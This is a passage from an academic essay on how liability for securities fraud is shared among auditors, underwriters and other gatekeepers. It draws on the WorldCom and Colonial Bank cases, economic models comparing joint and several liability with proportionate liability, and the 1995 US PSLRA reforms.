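Cote rejected the third warning sign, the personal finances of the chief executive, Bernard Ebbers. Ebbers had pledged essentially all of his WorldCom shares as security for loans, so a fall in the share price could ruin him. The banks knew more about this than the public did. But a motive to inflate the share price was not enough without some reason to think Ebbers was dishonest.

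The banks had a weaker argument about the quarterly accounts, which no auditor had certified. They asked the court to rule that an underwriter's investigation of accounting questions is reasonable if it relies on the auditor's review. Judge Cote refused, holding that a comfort letter is important evidence of diligence but cannot establish the defence by itself.

There was also evidence that the banks had doubts of their own. In February 2001 several lowered their internal credit ratings for WorldCom, and some then took steps to reduce their losses if it defaulted, while competing to sell its bonds. In its 2000 comfort letter, Andersen had said it knew of nothing in the quarterly accounts that broke accounting rules. The 2001 letters omitted that assurance. A J.P. Morgan banker and one of the underwriters' lawyers noticed the omission. A Salomon banker agreed that it was important to understand,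 but advised against getting "too vocal" because WorldCom was difficult to deal with on the subject.

The banks also argued that no reasonable investigation would have exposed the fraud, but Cote held that this made no difference. The defence depends on whether the underwriter investigated properly, regardless of what an investigation found or would have found. Underwriters therefore cannot use the but-for argument from the previous section, in which each careless monitor says that the loss would have happened anyway.

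It is hard to know whether the banks were right about the facts. The bondholders pointed to an internal report from April 2001 that put quarterly capital spending $544 million below the figure WorldCom published six days later. Anyone who had seen both documents would have had an obvious reason to ask about the difference, but the banks said that the managers would never have handed over anything so revealing. In 2002 WorldCom's internal auditors asked about an unfamiliar accounting label, and one of them then traced the false entries within hours. A few months earlier, the same department had completed an audit of capital spending and found no fraud.

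Cote ruled that the 2001 registration statement was false and left a jury to decide whether the banks had been diligent. Citigroup had already settled for $2.575 billion, and the other banks settled later.

### Colonial Bank, PwC and Crowe

Unlike WorldCom's underwriters, PwC could not say that auditing was someone else's job when Colonial Bank, an Alabama bank, failed in August 2009. PwC audited the accounts of the bank's parent company, and Crowe Horwath did the internal audit work, which tests whether a company's own controls are working. Business Law Today's *Potential Auditor Liability in the Wake of Colonial Bancgroup* notes that both firms failed to detect a fraud that went on for years.

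The fraud involved Taylor, Bean & Whitaker, a mortgage lender that borrowed from Colonial. According to Legal Newsline's *Judge finds PwC liable to FDIC*, the fraud began when Taylor Bean ran up large overdrafts and Colonial employees schemed to hide them. Managers in the mortgage department circulated an email with false explanations to give PwC's auditors if they noticed anything. Colonial ended up with large loans to Taylor Bean secured by assets that did not exist.

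Colonial's failure cost the deposit insurance fund $2.3 billion. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which runs the fund and took over the failed bank, sued both accounting firms, Crowe and PwC. The FDIC (2012) alleged that Crowe had consistently overlooked serious weaknesses in Colonial's controls and that PwC had missed huge holes in the bank's balance sheet. According to the FDIC, either firm would have discovered the fraud in time to prevent further losses if it had followed professional standards.

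Crowe argued that it owed Colonial no professional duty because it only supplied services and was not its internal auditor. Aubin (2014) reports that the judge then handling the case rejected this distinction as "reed thin". A firm that does a gatekeeper's work cannot avoid the duty that comes with it by calling itself a contractor.

The court tried the claim against PwC separately, without a jury, and in December 2017 Judge Barbara Rothstein found PwC negligent. She concluded that PwC would have uncovered the fraud early if it had checked individual mortgage documents to verify that the collateral existed. PwC had instead assigned a college intern to evaluate a $589 million account. According to a passage of the ruling quoted in CFO, a finance magazine, one of the fraudsters testified that a request for just ten loan files would have exposed the scheme.

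PwC objected that the court was making it the insurer of a fraud that state and federal banking regulators had also missed. But Accounting Today's *PwC ruled negligent in Colonial Bank auditing case* quotes Rothstein's finding that PwC had breached its own professional duties as Colonial's "independent, external auditor". Crowe's failure did not excuse PwC. If anything, weak internal controls are a reason for an external auditor to test more of the accounts itself.

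Other people's wrongdoing limited PwC's liability in two respects. The bank and its parent company could recover nothing because their employees had taken part in the fraud and obstructed the audits. The FDIC could recover only because of an earlier ruling in the case, which PwC called novel and planned to appeal. Rothstein also excluded more than $900 million in losses that arose when Taylor Bean sold the same loans twice. She held that Bank of America, which was supposed to safeguard mortgage securities, had allowed the double sales and was an "intervening cause".

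Rothstein set the damages at $625.3 million in July 2018. PwC had argued that the FDIC could recover at most $306.7 million (Carrier Management, 2018). Crowe had settled for $60 million that April, and according to Compliance Week, Rothstein noted in her ruling that PwC might be able to deduct this sum. A full deduction would have left PwC owing about $565 million. In March 2019 the FDIC announced that PwC had settled for $335 million.

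PwC paid about 85% of the $395 million that the FDIC collected from the two firms. The firms settled separately, one before the court had set damages and the other after, so the split is poor evidence of how a court would have divided the blame. Deloitte, which had audited Taylor Bean, paid a further $149.5 million over the same fraud.

### Dividing an audit openly

Auditors can also each check a different part of a company. For example, the lead auditor may leave a foreign subsidiary to a local firm. US standards usually require the lead auditor to supervise the other firm's work. But the lead auditor can instead publicly divide responsibility with that firm under *AS 1206*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates auditors of US-listed companies. The Center for Audit Quality (2024), an industry group, says the standard replaces *AS 1205* and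 applies to financial years ending on or after 15 December 2024. CPA Practice Advisor (2022), a trade publication, reports that such divisions are uncommon.

The lead auditor must tell the other firm in writing that it plans to divide responsibility. It must also get the firm to confirm in writing that it is independent and licensed, and satisfy itself that the firm knows the relevant US rules. The other firm must state that it followed the board's standards. The lead auditor must still make sure that someone tests how the subsidiary's figures were combined with the rest. If the lead auditor has doubts about the other firm, it must itself do the necessary work on the subsidiary, qualify or withhold its opinion, or resign.

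The lead auditor's public report then names the other firm and discloses how much of the company that firm audited, for example as a percentage of assets and revenue. In the model wording, the lead auditor states that it did not audit the subsidiary and that its opinion on the subsidiary's figures is "based solely on the report of Firm ABC".

The standard governs what auditors do and report, not how courts divide damages. But it prevents investors from thinking that two auditors checked something when only one did. WorldCom's bondholders, by contrast, saw a long list of underwriters and could not know that most of them had left the investigation to one or two banks.

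An open division also has a drawback, because the two audits become complementary checks. An error in the subsidiary gets through if Firm ABC misses it, however careful the lead auditor was. French law deals with this by requiring joint auditors to review each other's work.

### Getting gatekeepers to cooperate

A clear division of work does not help if a fraud becomes visible only when someone combines information from different gatekeepers. Tuch criticized theories in which any gatekeeper can stop a fraud alone for this reason. When gatekeepers depend on one another, a rule that makes each responsible only for its own specialism can leave a fraud undetected even if they all do their jobs. Tuch found such gaps in US securities law and suggested reforms that would compel gatekeepers to cooperate to fill them. He applied the same reasoning to proposals to make credit-rating agencies liable.

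In a later article, Tuch considers a proposal by Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels to require gatekeepers to report suspicions about their clients to a regulator. Gatekeepers that reported in good faith would be immune from some later claims. Tuch supports the idea but shows that the immunity is hard to design. If it is narrow, an underwriter that reports a suspicion creates a record that it saw a red flag, and must then investigate more thoroughly to keep its Section 11 defence. A broad immunity would leave the underwriter little reason to keep investigating after reporting.

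Tuch would also encourage gatekeepers on the same transaction to share information, because each may see nothing suspicious until they do. WorldCom partly supports this. The banks knew how its costs compared with its competitors' and how far their own credit departments had lost confidence in the company, while Andersen had access to the books. However, the lead banks and Andersen did talk before the 2001 sale. J.P. Morgan asked about accounting concerns, and Andersen said there were none. The banks could have pressed Andersen about the assurance missing from its comfort letters, but at least one banker preferred not to upset the client. A duty to share information would have helped only if it also gave the banks a reason to ask awkward questions.

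Colonial is a weaker example of interdependence. If reviewing ten loan files would have exposed the fraud, PwC did not need to combine its knowledge with Crowe's to find it.

### How much reliance to allow

The main argument for reliance is that it avoids paying twice for the same work. WorldCom's underwriters warned that companies would find it more expensive to raise money if every underwriter had to hire its own accountants to repeat the audit. Cote also quotes a 1981 dissent by US Supreme Court Justice Lewis Powell, who thought it reasonable "almost by definition" to rely on accounts that public accountants had certified, and said accountants should answer for their own mistakes.

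Underwriters may also have very little time to investigate. Large companies can register securities in advance, then choose an underwriter and start selling within hours. Several law professors have concluded that a serious investigation is no longer realistic in such sales, and one suggested that underwriters should be liable only for recklessness. The SEC answered that underwriters can study likely clients in advance and need not go ahead with a sale until they have finished investigating.

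In the example of two monitors looking for the same error, a careful second check reduced the expected harm by 10 if the first monitor had been careful and by 20 if it had been careless. If the check costs 15, it is wasteful duplication after a careful audit but worthwhile after a careless one, so the underwriter should rely on the auditor only if the auditor was careful. The underwriter cannot observe that care directly, but a red flag is evidence of carelessness. The rule that an underwriter may rely on audited accounts until it has reason to doubt them therefore approximates the efficient rule reasonably well.

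But those figures assume that even a careless monitor looks at the accounts itself and sometimes catches what the other missed. An underwriter that adopts the auditor's conclusion repeats every one of the auditor's mistakes. If the auditor is careful and misses the error a third of the time, the expected harm is then 30, compared with 20 if the underwriter makes a careless check of its own and 10 if it makes a careful one. If the auditor is careless, the expected harm is 60, compared with 40 if the underwriter makes a careless check. Adding more underwriters who all rely on the same audit does not reduce the expected harm.

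Cote pointed out that underwriters can make many kinds of independent checks that go beyond collecting a comfort letter but fall short of auditing a company again. In an earlier case that she discusses, Software Toolworks' underwriters found a memorandum showing that the company had backdated a sales contract. They demanded an explanation from the auditor, insisted on written confirmation of particular contracts and asked other accounting firms about the accounting method. An appeals court held that this was a reasonable investigation, but added that the underwriters could not have relied on the audit if they had found the memorandum and done nothing.

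The missing checks in WorldCom and Colonial both look inexpensive. Comparing WorldCom's costs with its competitors' required only public documents, and ten loan files are a small sample for an account worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The checks seem easier in hindsight than they were, because the auditors and underwriters did not know which figures were false. Even so, the losses were so large that an inexpensive check would have been worth making even if it had only a small chance of exposing the false figures.

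A rule based only on red flags also gives gatekeepers a reason to ask fewer questions, because they will then find fewer red flags. The law limits this by expecting underwriters to know the company's filings and its industry, so they cannot plead ignorance of a warning that a prudent person would have seen. But that expectation cannot cover facts that emerge only when someone asks. For quarterly accounts, Section 11 solves the problem by requiring an investigation whether or not there are warning signs, so an underwriter gains nothing by avoiding a conversation that might reveal one.

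## Insolvent wrongdoers and gatekeepers with unequal means

A gatekeeper that must check for itself will still weigh the cost of checking against what it would pay for missing a problem. When the primary wrongdoer has no money, that amount depends heavily on the liability rule.

Suppose a careful audit costs 5 and prevents an expected loss of 10, for which a court would assign 80% of the fault to the manager and 20% to the auditor. If the manager can pay, the auditor ends up with 20% of the loss under either rule. The careful audit saves the auditor only 2, so the auditor will not spend 5 on it. But the manager bears the other 8, which gives the manager a reason to avoid the fraud or to pay for a better audit.

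If the manager has no money, the auditor bears the whole loss under joint and several liability. A careful audit then saves the auditor 10, so it checks. Under proportionate liability, a careful audit still saves it only 2, so it does not check. Investors bear the other 8, but they cannot inspect the company's books. The uncollectible share therefore weakens incentives as well as compensation, because nobody who could have prevented that part of the loss has to pay for it.

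A second gatekeeper weakens the effect of joint and several liability. In the $100 million fraud, the auditor bore 67% of the loss when the solvent gatekeepers split the manager's share by relative fault. The careful audit would then save the auditor $6.7 million, which is still enough to justify its cost. Under ordinary contribution, the auditor would bear either 90% or 20% of the loss, depending on whom investors pursued first. If it thought these equally likely, it would expect to bear 55%, and the audit would only just be worth its cost.

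Proportionate liability works better if a negligent auditor owes its share of the full loss, not only of the part that care would have prevented. If a careful audit costs 5 and reduces the expected loss from 30 to 20, an auditor with a 20% share of the full loss spends 5 to avoid an expected liability of 6. If it owed 20% of only the preventable 10, it would avoid a liability of just 2, which is less than the audit costs.

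### When the gatekeeper has limited wealth

These examples assume that the auditor can pay whatever it owes. If it cannot, making it liable for more may have the opposite effect. Kornhauser and Revesz show this with their two firms that share a landfill, this time under strict liability. One firm has no assets, so it ignores liability and dumps as much waste as it finds useful. The other has a fixed amount of wealth.

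If the second firm is rich enough, joint and several liability makes it pay for all the damage, so it dumps the amount that is best for society, given what the first firm is doing. Under proportionate liability, it pays only for its own share and dumps somewhat more. But if the damages would take everything it has however much it dumps, it behaves like the firm with no assets. Kornhauser and Revesz call this a "domino" effect. It occurs at higher levels of wealth under joint and several liability, because the second firm owes more.

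The same thing can happen to an auditor if a fraud grows until someone finds it, as Colonial's did. Suppose the manager is bankrupt and more thorough testing would expose the fraud earlier. The figures are in millions of dollars.

| Testing | Cost of testing | Investors' loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Basic | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Thorough | 20 | 30 | 50 |

Thorough testing is best for society. A wealthy auditor that is liable for the whole loss will choose it, because it then bears the costs in the last column. If the auditor is liable for only 40% of the loss, the three options cost it 40, 30 and 32, so it chooses basic testing.

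An auditor with only $40 million to lose will make a different choice. Suppose testing takes staff time but does not reduce the assets available to pay damages. Under joint and several liability, the auditor loses its $40 million if it does no testing. Basic testing costs $10 million and still leaves a loss of $50 million, of which the auditor can pay only $40 million before it is bankrupt, so its total cost is $50 million. Thorough testing also costs it $50 million, made up of $20 million for the testing and $30 million in damages. The auditor therefore does no testing. Under proportionate liability, it tests, because basic testing costs it $30 million, including damages, and doing nothing costs it $40 million.

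| Auditor's wealth | Joint and several liability | Proportionate liability | Better rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 30 | No testing | No testing | No difference |
| 30 to 50 | No testing | Basic testing | Proportionate |
| Above 50 | Thorough testing | Basic testing | Joint and several |

In the middle of the three ranges in Kornhauser and Revesz's model, even investors do better under proportionate liability. If the auditor has $40 million, investors lose $100 million under joint and several liability and collect $40 million, so they bear $60 million. Under proportionate liability, they lose $50 million and collect $20 million, so they bear $30 million.

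An auditor's range depends on its wealth relative to the possible loss. A firm could be in the top range when it audits a small manufacturer and in the middle range when it audits a large bank. According to *Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability*, the liability rule also affects gatekeepers' risk of insolvency because it changes what the victim's claim is worth.

The result depends on the auditor's work reducing the size of the loss. If testing only made a fixed loss of $100 million less likely, an auditor with $30 million and a 20% share would lose $30 million under joint and several liability and $20 million under proportionate liability, so joint and several liability would give it the stronger reason to test. Kornhauser and Revesz also report work by Watts in which each party's probability of insolvency is independent of the other's, so no domino effect is possible. Under negligence,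 too, they find that neither rule is always better.

### Proportional liability for a single injurer

*The Robustness Case for Proportional Liability* (Stremitzer and Tabbach, 2014) offers another argument for a proportional rule. It shows that such a rule works well when injurers may be insolvent and courts may demand the wrong amount of care. In its model, a single injurer pays the harm multiplied by the probability that its negligence caused it, so the rule does not divide a loss among several defendants.

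For example, suppose negligence raises the chance of an accident from 40% to 50%. One accident in five is then due to the negligence, so a negligent injurer pays 20% of the harm from each accident. In general, if *p* is the probability of an accident at the injurer's actual level of care and *q* is the probability at the level the court requires, the injurer pays a fraction (*p* − *q*)/*p* of the harm and does not pay for the rest, which would probably have happened anyway.

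Stremitzer and Tabbach mainly compare this with "full liability", under which a negligent injurer pays for all the harm. They argue that courts often award full damages when they cannot tell whether negligence caused an accident. The example below shows how the two rules differ for an auditor if a missed error would cost investors 100.

| Audit | Cost | Chance of loss | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
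| Careless | 0 | 50% | 50 |
| Normal | 10 | 30% | 40 |
| Exhaustive | 18 | 25% | 43 |

A normal audit is best, but a court that already knows about the error may conclude that only an exhaustive audit would have been careful enough. Under full liability, a wealthy auditor would then face expected costs of 50 for a careless audit, 40 for a normal one and 18 for an exhaustive one, so it would choose the exhaustive audit. Under Stremitzer and Tabbach's rule, it would pay only for the risk above 25%. Its expected costs would fall to 25 for a careless audit and 15 for a normal one but stay at 18 for an exhaustive one, so it would choose the normal audit.

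An auditor with only 32 to lose would take more care under the proportional rule than under full liability. Under full liability, it would choose a careless audit, which would cost it 16 on average, compared with 18 for an exhaustive audit and 19.6 for a normal one. Under the proportional rule, a careless audit would still have an expected cost of 16, because the auditor would owe 50 after a loss and lose everything. With a normal audit, it would owe about 17 after a loss, which it could pay, and its total expected cost would be 15.

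Stremitzer and Tabbach prove that their proportional rule is never worse than full liability, whatever the injurer's wealth. The two rules lead to the same level of care if the court's standard is right or too low. The proportional rule is also at least as good as strict liability if the standard is right or too high, but if the standard is too low, either the proportional rule or strict liability may be better. They think courts and regulators are more likely to require too much care than too little, partly because of hindsight.

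Stremitzer and Tabbach also compare proportionate liability with a rule that makes negligent injurers pay in full when their negligence caused the harm and nothing when it did not. Paying 20 after every accident has the same expected cost as paying 100 after one accident in five, but an injurer with only 20 can afford only the smaller payments. They conclude that courts should sometimes refuse evidence about what caused a particular accident, even if it costs nothing to obtain. They make an exception for cases where the standard of care is too high and money spent on care leaves the injurer less to pay damages with, because either rule could then be better.

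None of this supports limiting an auditor's liability to its share of the fault. In the $100 million fraud, the auditor's carelessness was a but-for cause of the whole loss, so it would have to pay the full $100 million under Stremitzer and Tabbach's rule. Stremitzer and Tabbach note that their model omits the interaction between defendants that Kornhauser and Revesz's results depend on.

### How an auditor's share can reward effort

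So far, the auditor's share of the fault has been held fixed. If a court would assign a smaller share to an auditor that did more work, proportionate liability could make the auditor work harder than joint and several liability would, even though the auditor owes less.

Suppose the chance that a fraud occurs and the auditor misses it is 20% if the auditor is careless and 15% if it is careful. The fraud costs investors 100, and the manager cannot pay. Under joint and several liability, being careful reduces the auditor's expected damages from 20 to 15, a saving of 5. With a fixed 50% share, they fall from 10 to 7.5, a saving of 2.5. If the court instead assigns 50% of the fault to a careless auditor and 20% to a careful one, expected damages fall from 10 to 3, a saving of 7. The auditor then expects to owe less than under joint and several liability whether or not it is careful, but it saves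 more by being careful.

The reason is that proportionate liability excuses the auditor from part of the loss, and here it excuses more if the auditor is careful. A careless auditor avoids paying an expected 10, while a careful one avoids 12. Because of that extra 2, taking care saves the auditor 7 under proportionate liability, compared with 5 under joint and several liability. If the amount excused fell with effort, as it does with a fixed share, proportionate liability would weaken the incentive to take care.

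This works only if a careful auditor might still be liable. If courts applied a negligence rule perfectly, a careful auditor would owe nothing, so being careful would save the auditor 20 under joint and several liability but only 10 under proportionate liability with a 50% share.

Proportionate liability can also lead to too much effort. If the careful audit costs 6, the auditor in the example will do it under proportionate liability, although it prevents an expected loss of only 5. This is wasteful unless better audits also discourage managers from committing fraud.

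### Models of auditors and managers

*An Analysis of Auditor Liability Rules* (Narayanan, 1994) was among the first economic papers to compare the two rules for auditors. In such models, the auditor chooses how much effort to make, and others cannot fully observe that effort. Feess and Nell (1998), in *The Manager and the Auditor in a Double Moral Hazard Setting*, criticize Narayanan and others for taking the manager's behaviour as given. When it is given, the comparison depends on the same balance as in the last example. The auditor's total exposure is smaller under proportionate liability, but its share may fall as it works harder.

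Chan and Pae (1998), in *An Analysis of the Economic Consequences of the Proportionate Liability Rule*, model investors' decision whether to sue as well as the auditor's choice of effort. They find that moving to proportionate liability can reduce audit effort, lawsuits, audit fees and the market price of the company, but can still make society better off. For example, if weaker audits add 3 to investors' expected losses but save 2 in audit costs and 2 in legal costs, society gains 1. A model that measured only audit quality would leave out those savings and show a loss.

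Hillegeist (1999), in *Financial Reporting and Auditing Under Alternative Damage Apportionment Rules*, introduced a multiplier on the auditor's share of the damages, which makes several liability rules easy to compare. A multiplier of 1 gives pure proportionate liability. If the auditor's share is 20%, a multiplier of 5 makes the auditor pay everything, as under joint and several liability with a bankrupt manager. Values in between describe mixed rules, such as the 1995 US statute, which can add up to 50% to an auditor's share.

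Yu (2006), in *Credibility of Financial Reporting and Auditor Independence Under Alternative Legal Systems*, uses this multiplier in a model designed for a laboratory experiment. The auditor chooses high or low effort, the manager is bankrupt by the end of the trial, and the auditor's assigned share does not depend on its effort. If the company's true results are poor, the auditor discovers this 70% of the time with high effort and 30% with low effort. If it misses the problem and investors sue, the court finds it negligent 30% of the time after high effort and 70% after low effort.

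With Yu's probabilities, an auditor that makes little effort has a 49% chance of both missing the problem and losing in court, assuming that investors sue. High effort reduces this to 9%. If the damages are 100, high effort saves the auditor 40 in expected damages under joint and several liability. With a 20% share, it saves 8 under pure proportionate liability and 12 with the 50% addition. When the share is fixed, the incentive to make high effort is proportional to the fraction of damages the auditor must pay.

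Hillegeist measures audit failure as the probability that a company with a favourable audited report is actually a bad one. This depends on how often managers misreport as well as on how often auditors miss it. So even if a weaker incentive for auditors made audits worse, failures could in principle become rarer, provided managers also misreported less.

A game shows why the manager's response matters. A check costs the auditor 5 and always exposes a fraud. A missed fraud costs investors 100. The manager gains 10 from a fraud that succeeds and loses the equivalent of 30, through prison or a ruined career, if the auditor catches it. The manager would always cheat if the auditor never checked, and would never cheat if the auditor always checked, which would make checking pointless. In equilibrium, therefore, the auditor checks at random and the manager cheats at random.

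The auditor is willing to check some of the time only if checking and not checking cost it the same. Under joint and several liability, this happens when the chance of fraud is 5%, because 5% of the auditor's liability of 100 equals the checking cost of 5. Under proportionate liability, an auditor with a 20% share owes only 20, so the chance of fraud has to rise to 25%. The auditor checks a quarter of the time under both rules, because that rate makes the manager indifferent between committing fraud and not. Fraud is therefore five times as common under proportionate liability, and investors' expected losses before compensation rise from 3.75 to 18.75.

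If checking becomes more valuable to the auditor, fraud must become rarer before the auditor stops checking. Checking can become more valuable when the auditor's share of liability falls sharply with effort. Patterson and Wright (2003), in *Evidence of Fraud, Audit Risk and Audit Liability Regimes*, study an auditor who chooses effort while the manager decides strategically whether to commit fraud. They find that when an audit produces conclusive evidence, proportionate liability reduces audit risk, the risk that a fraud goes undetected, if it offers large "marginal liability relief", the reduction in liability that the auditor gets by working harder.

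Their result fails when the evidence is inconclusive and the auditor must also interpret it, probably because reducing liability for hard work makes it less costly to approve doubtful accounts. Suppose an auditor works hard and finds evidence suggesting a 30% chance of fraud. Refusing to approve the accounts would cost it 10 in lost business. If it would owe the full loss of 100, approving them has an expected cost of 30, so it refuses. If its hard work has reduced its share to 20%, the expected cost is only 6, so it approves them.

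簡's (2004) master's thesis, *The impact of auditor's legal liability on management fraud and audit effort*, builds on their model and is more favourable to proportionate liability. It finds that large relief for audit quality reduces both fraud and audit failures in two settings, one where audit quality depends only on effort and one where it also depends on the amount of fraud. This does not contradict Patterson and Wright, because neither setting is the one in which the auditor has to interpret doubtful evidence.

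The case for proportionate liability in these models therefore depends on courts being able to see how hard the auditor worked and reduce its share accordingly, which they are poorly placed to do. The auditor also has to know in advance that extra work will reduce its share, and it can have little confidence of that when a jury divides fault in percentages after a collapse.

Under strict liability, any fixed division of the loss dilutes incentives. To counter this, Feess and Nell instead propose a contract in which the manager pays the auditor a bonus for finding a false statement. Suppose an efficient audit misses 20% of false statements, each of which would cost investors 100. The manager would bear 20% of the loss and pay the auditor 20 for each false statement caught.

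Under this contract, an auditor that missed a false statement would pay damages of 80 and lose a bonus of 20, so it would face the full cost of 100. The manager would pay 20 for every false statement, whether or not the auditor found it, and 20 is the expected harm from a false statement when the audit is efficient. Both would therefore choose the right amount of care. However, Feess and Nell acknowledge that professional codes prohibit such bonuses for auditors. The contract also does not help when the manager is insolvent, because the manager must have the money to pay.

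### Watching partners and refusing clients

Joint liability also gives gatekeepers a financial reason to monitor one another, because each may have to pay for the others' mistakes. Faure (2016), in *Attribution of Liability*, credits this argument to Tom Tietenberg. In the $100 million fraud, the auditor pays $67 million under joint and several liability if the fraud gets through, assuming the gatekeepers split the manager's share by relative fault. It pays nothing if the underwriter catches the fraud. Each percentage point the auditor cuts from the chance that the fraud gets through would therefore save it an expected $670,000, compared with $200,000 under proportionate liability.

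Under joint and several liability, what a gatekeeper owes also depends on whether the other gatekeepers can pay. If the underwriter went bankrupt along with the manager, the auditor would owe $100 million instead of $67 million. Under proportionate liability, it would owe $20 million either way. The auditor has a reason to ask how much insurance the underwriter carries only if it might have to pay the underwriter's share.

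But under a negligence rule the auditor's interests conflict. Before the sale, it wants the underwriter to be careful and catch any fraud. If the fraud gets through anyway, the auditor wants a court to find that the underwriter was careless, because a careful underwriter would owe nothing and leave the auditor liable for the whole $100 million. An underwriter that expects the auditor to collect evidence against it may say less about what it has and has not checked. This could discourage the cooperation between gatekeepers that Tuch wants the law to compel.

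Monitoring also has to be practical. Faure thinks monitoring may work when a few firms share a landfill but could be prohibitively expensive when many parties are involved. An auditor could probably keep track of one lead underwriter, but not of every bank in a large offering.

A gatekeeper that cannot make its partner more careful may be able to avoid dealing with it. Boyd and Ingberman (1996), in *The "Polluter Pays Principle"*, note that firms cannot refuse to deal with one another in the models of Kornhauser and Revesz and of Tietenberg. Boyd and Ingberman model contractors who buy from a polluting supplier and may have to pay for its pollution if the supplier goes bankrupt. The contractors can see the supplier's capital but not how safe it is. A supplier with more to lose has more reason to be safe, so contractors treat its capital as a sign of its safety. This gives suppliers a reason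 to invest more in both capital and safety.

In this model, joint and several and proportionate liability have the same effects if all the contractors are equally wealthy, but different effects if some are richer than others. Suppose a bankrupt supplier leaves $100 million of unpaid damages and has two contractors, one of which has only $10 million. Under proportionate liability, the richer contractor pays $50 million and the victims bear $40 million. Under joint and several liability, the richer contractor pays $90 million. A rich contractor may therefore avoid a supplier whose other customers are poor, even if that supplier is the cheapest.

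Boyd and Ingberman conclude that extended liability can make suppliers safer but can also prevent deals that would have lowered production costs. Proportionate liability can therefore be better overall. Unlike the contractors they study, an auditor can reduce the risk directly, so the case for joint and several liability is stronger for auditors. But that rule could also lead a large audit firm to refuse to work on an offering with a small, thinly insured underwriter.

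The same pressure affects which clients a gatekeeper accepts. Suppose an auditor expects to earn $500,000 from a new client, and there is a 1% chance that it will carelessly miss a $100 million fraud. If it is the only gatekeeper and the client's manager has no money, its expected liability is $1 million under joint and several liability and $200,000 under proportionate liability with a 20% share. It would accept the client under proportionate liability, but under joint and several liability it would refuse unless the client paid a higher fee. If the manager could pay, the auditor would accept under both rules. Joint and several liability therefore makes auditors especially wary of clients with little money.

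Gatekeepers are supposed to refuse dishonest clients, but an auditor often cannot tell a fraudulent company from an honest young one with few assets, and may turn both away. Faure warns that when some parties are insolvent, joint and several liability may lead the solvent ones to cut back or abandon useful activities rather than take more care. Faure favours proportionate liability in that situation on economic grounds, but adds that legislators must also decide whether victims or businesses should bear the risk of insolvency.

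Insurance could reduce these problems, although joint and several liability makes insurance harder to price. An auditor's insurer has to estimate both how careful the auditor is and whether the auditor's partners and clients will be able to pay. Some writers conclude that such liability is uninsurable. Faure is less sure, because an insurer will sometimes pay for other firms' mistakes, and those firms will sometimes pay for its client's mistakes. The two effects could cancel out in theory, but they are difficult to calculate, which may raise premiums.

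Insurance also changes a gatekeeper's wealth range. In the testing example, the auditor with $40 million did nothing under joint and several liability because it would have gone bankrupt anyway. With $60 million of insurance, it could pay the entire loss. But it would have a reason to test thoroughly only if the insurer charged careless auditors more or made them bear enough of each loss.

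## The 1995 US move to proportionate liability for auditors

By the early 1990s, large US accounting firms had difficulty insuring themselves against lawsuits, and they blamed joint and several liability. Mednick and Peck, who both worked for Arthur Andersen, one of the six largest firms, made the firms' case in *Proportionality* (1994). They reported that the six faced more than $30 billion in pending claims, over twenty times their partners' combined capital. Lawsuits and insurance, net of what insurers paid out, cost the firms 7.7% of their accounting and audit revenue in 1990 and 10.9% in 1992. The seventh-largest firm, Laventhol & Horwath, had already gone bankrupt.

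Audit firms complained mainly that joint and several liability forced them to settle weak cases. In a Senate debate in the Congressional Record (1995), Senator D'Amato of New York described a firm that was 2% responsible for a $100 million fraud but might have to pay for all of it. He argued that even with a 90% chance of winning, such a firm would rather settle for a few million dollars than risk ruin.

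The firms' own figures only partly support this argument. In the securities fraud cases that ended in their 1991 financial year, the average claim was for $83 million. The accounting firm paid an average of $2.7 million to the investors and $3.5 million to its lawyers. Mednick and Peck took the small payments as a sign that most of the claims had little merit. But the payments also suggest that firms rarely came close to paying for a whole loss. Changing how defendants share damages also does not in itself reduce the cost of defending a case, and Laventhol's former chief executive blamed the cost of winning cases more than the risk of losing them. Mednick and Peck answered that lawyers would have less reason to sue accountants if they could collect less from them.

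Opponents feared that fraud victims would go unpaid whenever the main wrongdoer was bankrupt. Their example was Charles Keating, whose savings bank, Lincoln, collapsed after investors had bought its parent's worthless bonds. Keating was bankrupt, but the investors recovered $262 million, much of it from professionals and others who had helped him. Senator Bryan of Nevada estimated that the bill would have cut that recovery by tens of millions of dollars, perhaps more than $100 million. Senator Dodd of Connecticut, who supported the bill, replied that it would also require auditors to report a fraud to the SEC if the company's board did nothing. That requirement might have stopped Keating sooner, but it does not address Bryan's point about who pays the victims when the main wrongdoer cannot.

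The SEC's chairman, Arthur Levitt, agreed with opponents of proportionate liability that professionals who recklessly assist a fraud should bear the risk of loss before investors do. Two of his predecessors, Richard Breeden and David Ruder, wanted to change the rule of joint and several liability. President Clinton vetoed the bill, but Congress overrode the veto, and the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 became law on 22 December. Its liability rules appear under the heading "Reduction of Coercive Settlements".

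### Knowing and reckless violations

The new rules are in section 78u-4(f) of title 15 of the US Code, *Private securities litigation* (2001). They apply to lawsuits under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which investors use when they have bought or sold shares because of false information. The most important claim, under section 10(b), requires proof that the defendant acted knowingly or recklessly. The Supreme Court decided in 1976 that negligence was not enough. An auditor that was merely careless was therefore not liable under section 10(b) before 1995, and this has not changed.

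Before the reform, reckless defendants were jointly and severally liable along with those who had lied deliberately. Now a defendant is jointly and severally liable only if the jury, or the judge in a trial without one, specifically finds that it knowingly broke the law. For a false statement, the defendant must have actually known that the statement was false and that others were likely to rely on it. The Act expressly excludes recklessness from the definition of a knowing violation.

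Senator Sarbanes of Maryland objected that reckless defendants did not deserve the protection of proportionate liability, and he warned that the bill would reward ignorance. He read out the definition courts generally use, under which recklessness is worse than gross negligence and amounts to "an extreme departure from the standards of ordinary care". The definition also requires the danger of misleading investors to be so obvious that the defendant must have been aware of it.

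Supporters answered that juries do not apply the definition so strictly. Mednick and Peck argue that after a company collapses, jurors find it hard to tell an honest misjudgment from a reckless one. They cite a case in which the SEC accused the accounting firm Price Waterhouse of recklessness over an audit of 1980 accounts, and a federal judge rejected every claim. The case shows that even an expert regulator can misjudge an audit, but the judge was able to apply the distinction.

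### Dividing the fault

The court must ask the jury whether each defendant broke the securities laws, whether they did so knowingly, and what percentage of the total fault was theirs. It must ask the same questions about anyone else whom a party accuses of contributing to the loss, including people who have already settled. The jury must consider both what each defendant did and how far that conduct caused the loss.

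The court is not allowed to tell jurors how the percentages of fault they assign will affect what investors collect. A jury that assigns 20% of the fault to an auditor is therefore not told that a bankrupt manager's share may go unpaid. This makes it harder for sympathetic jurors to raise the auditor's percentage so that investors recover more.

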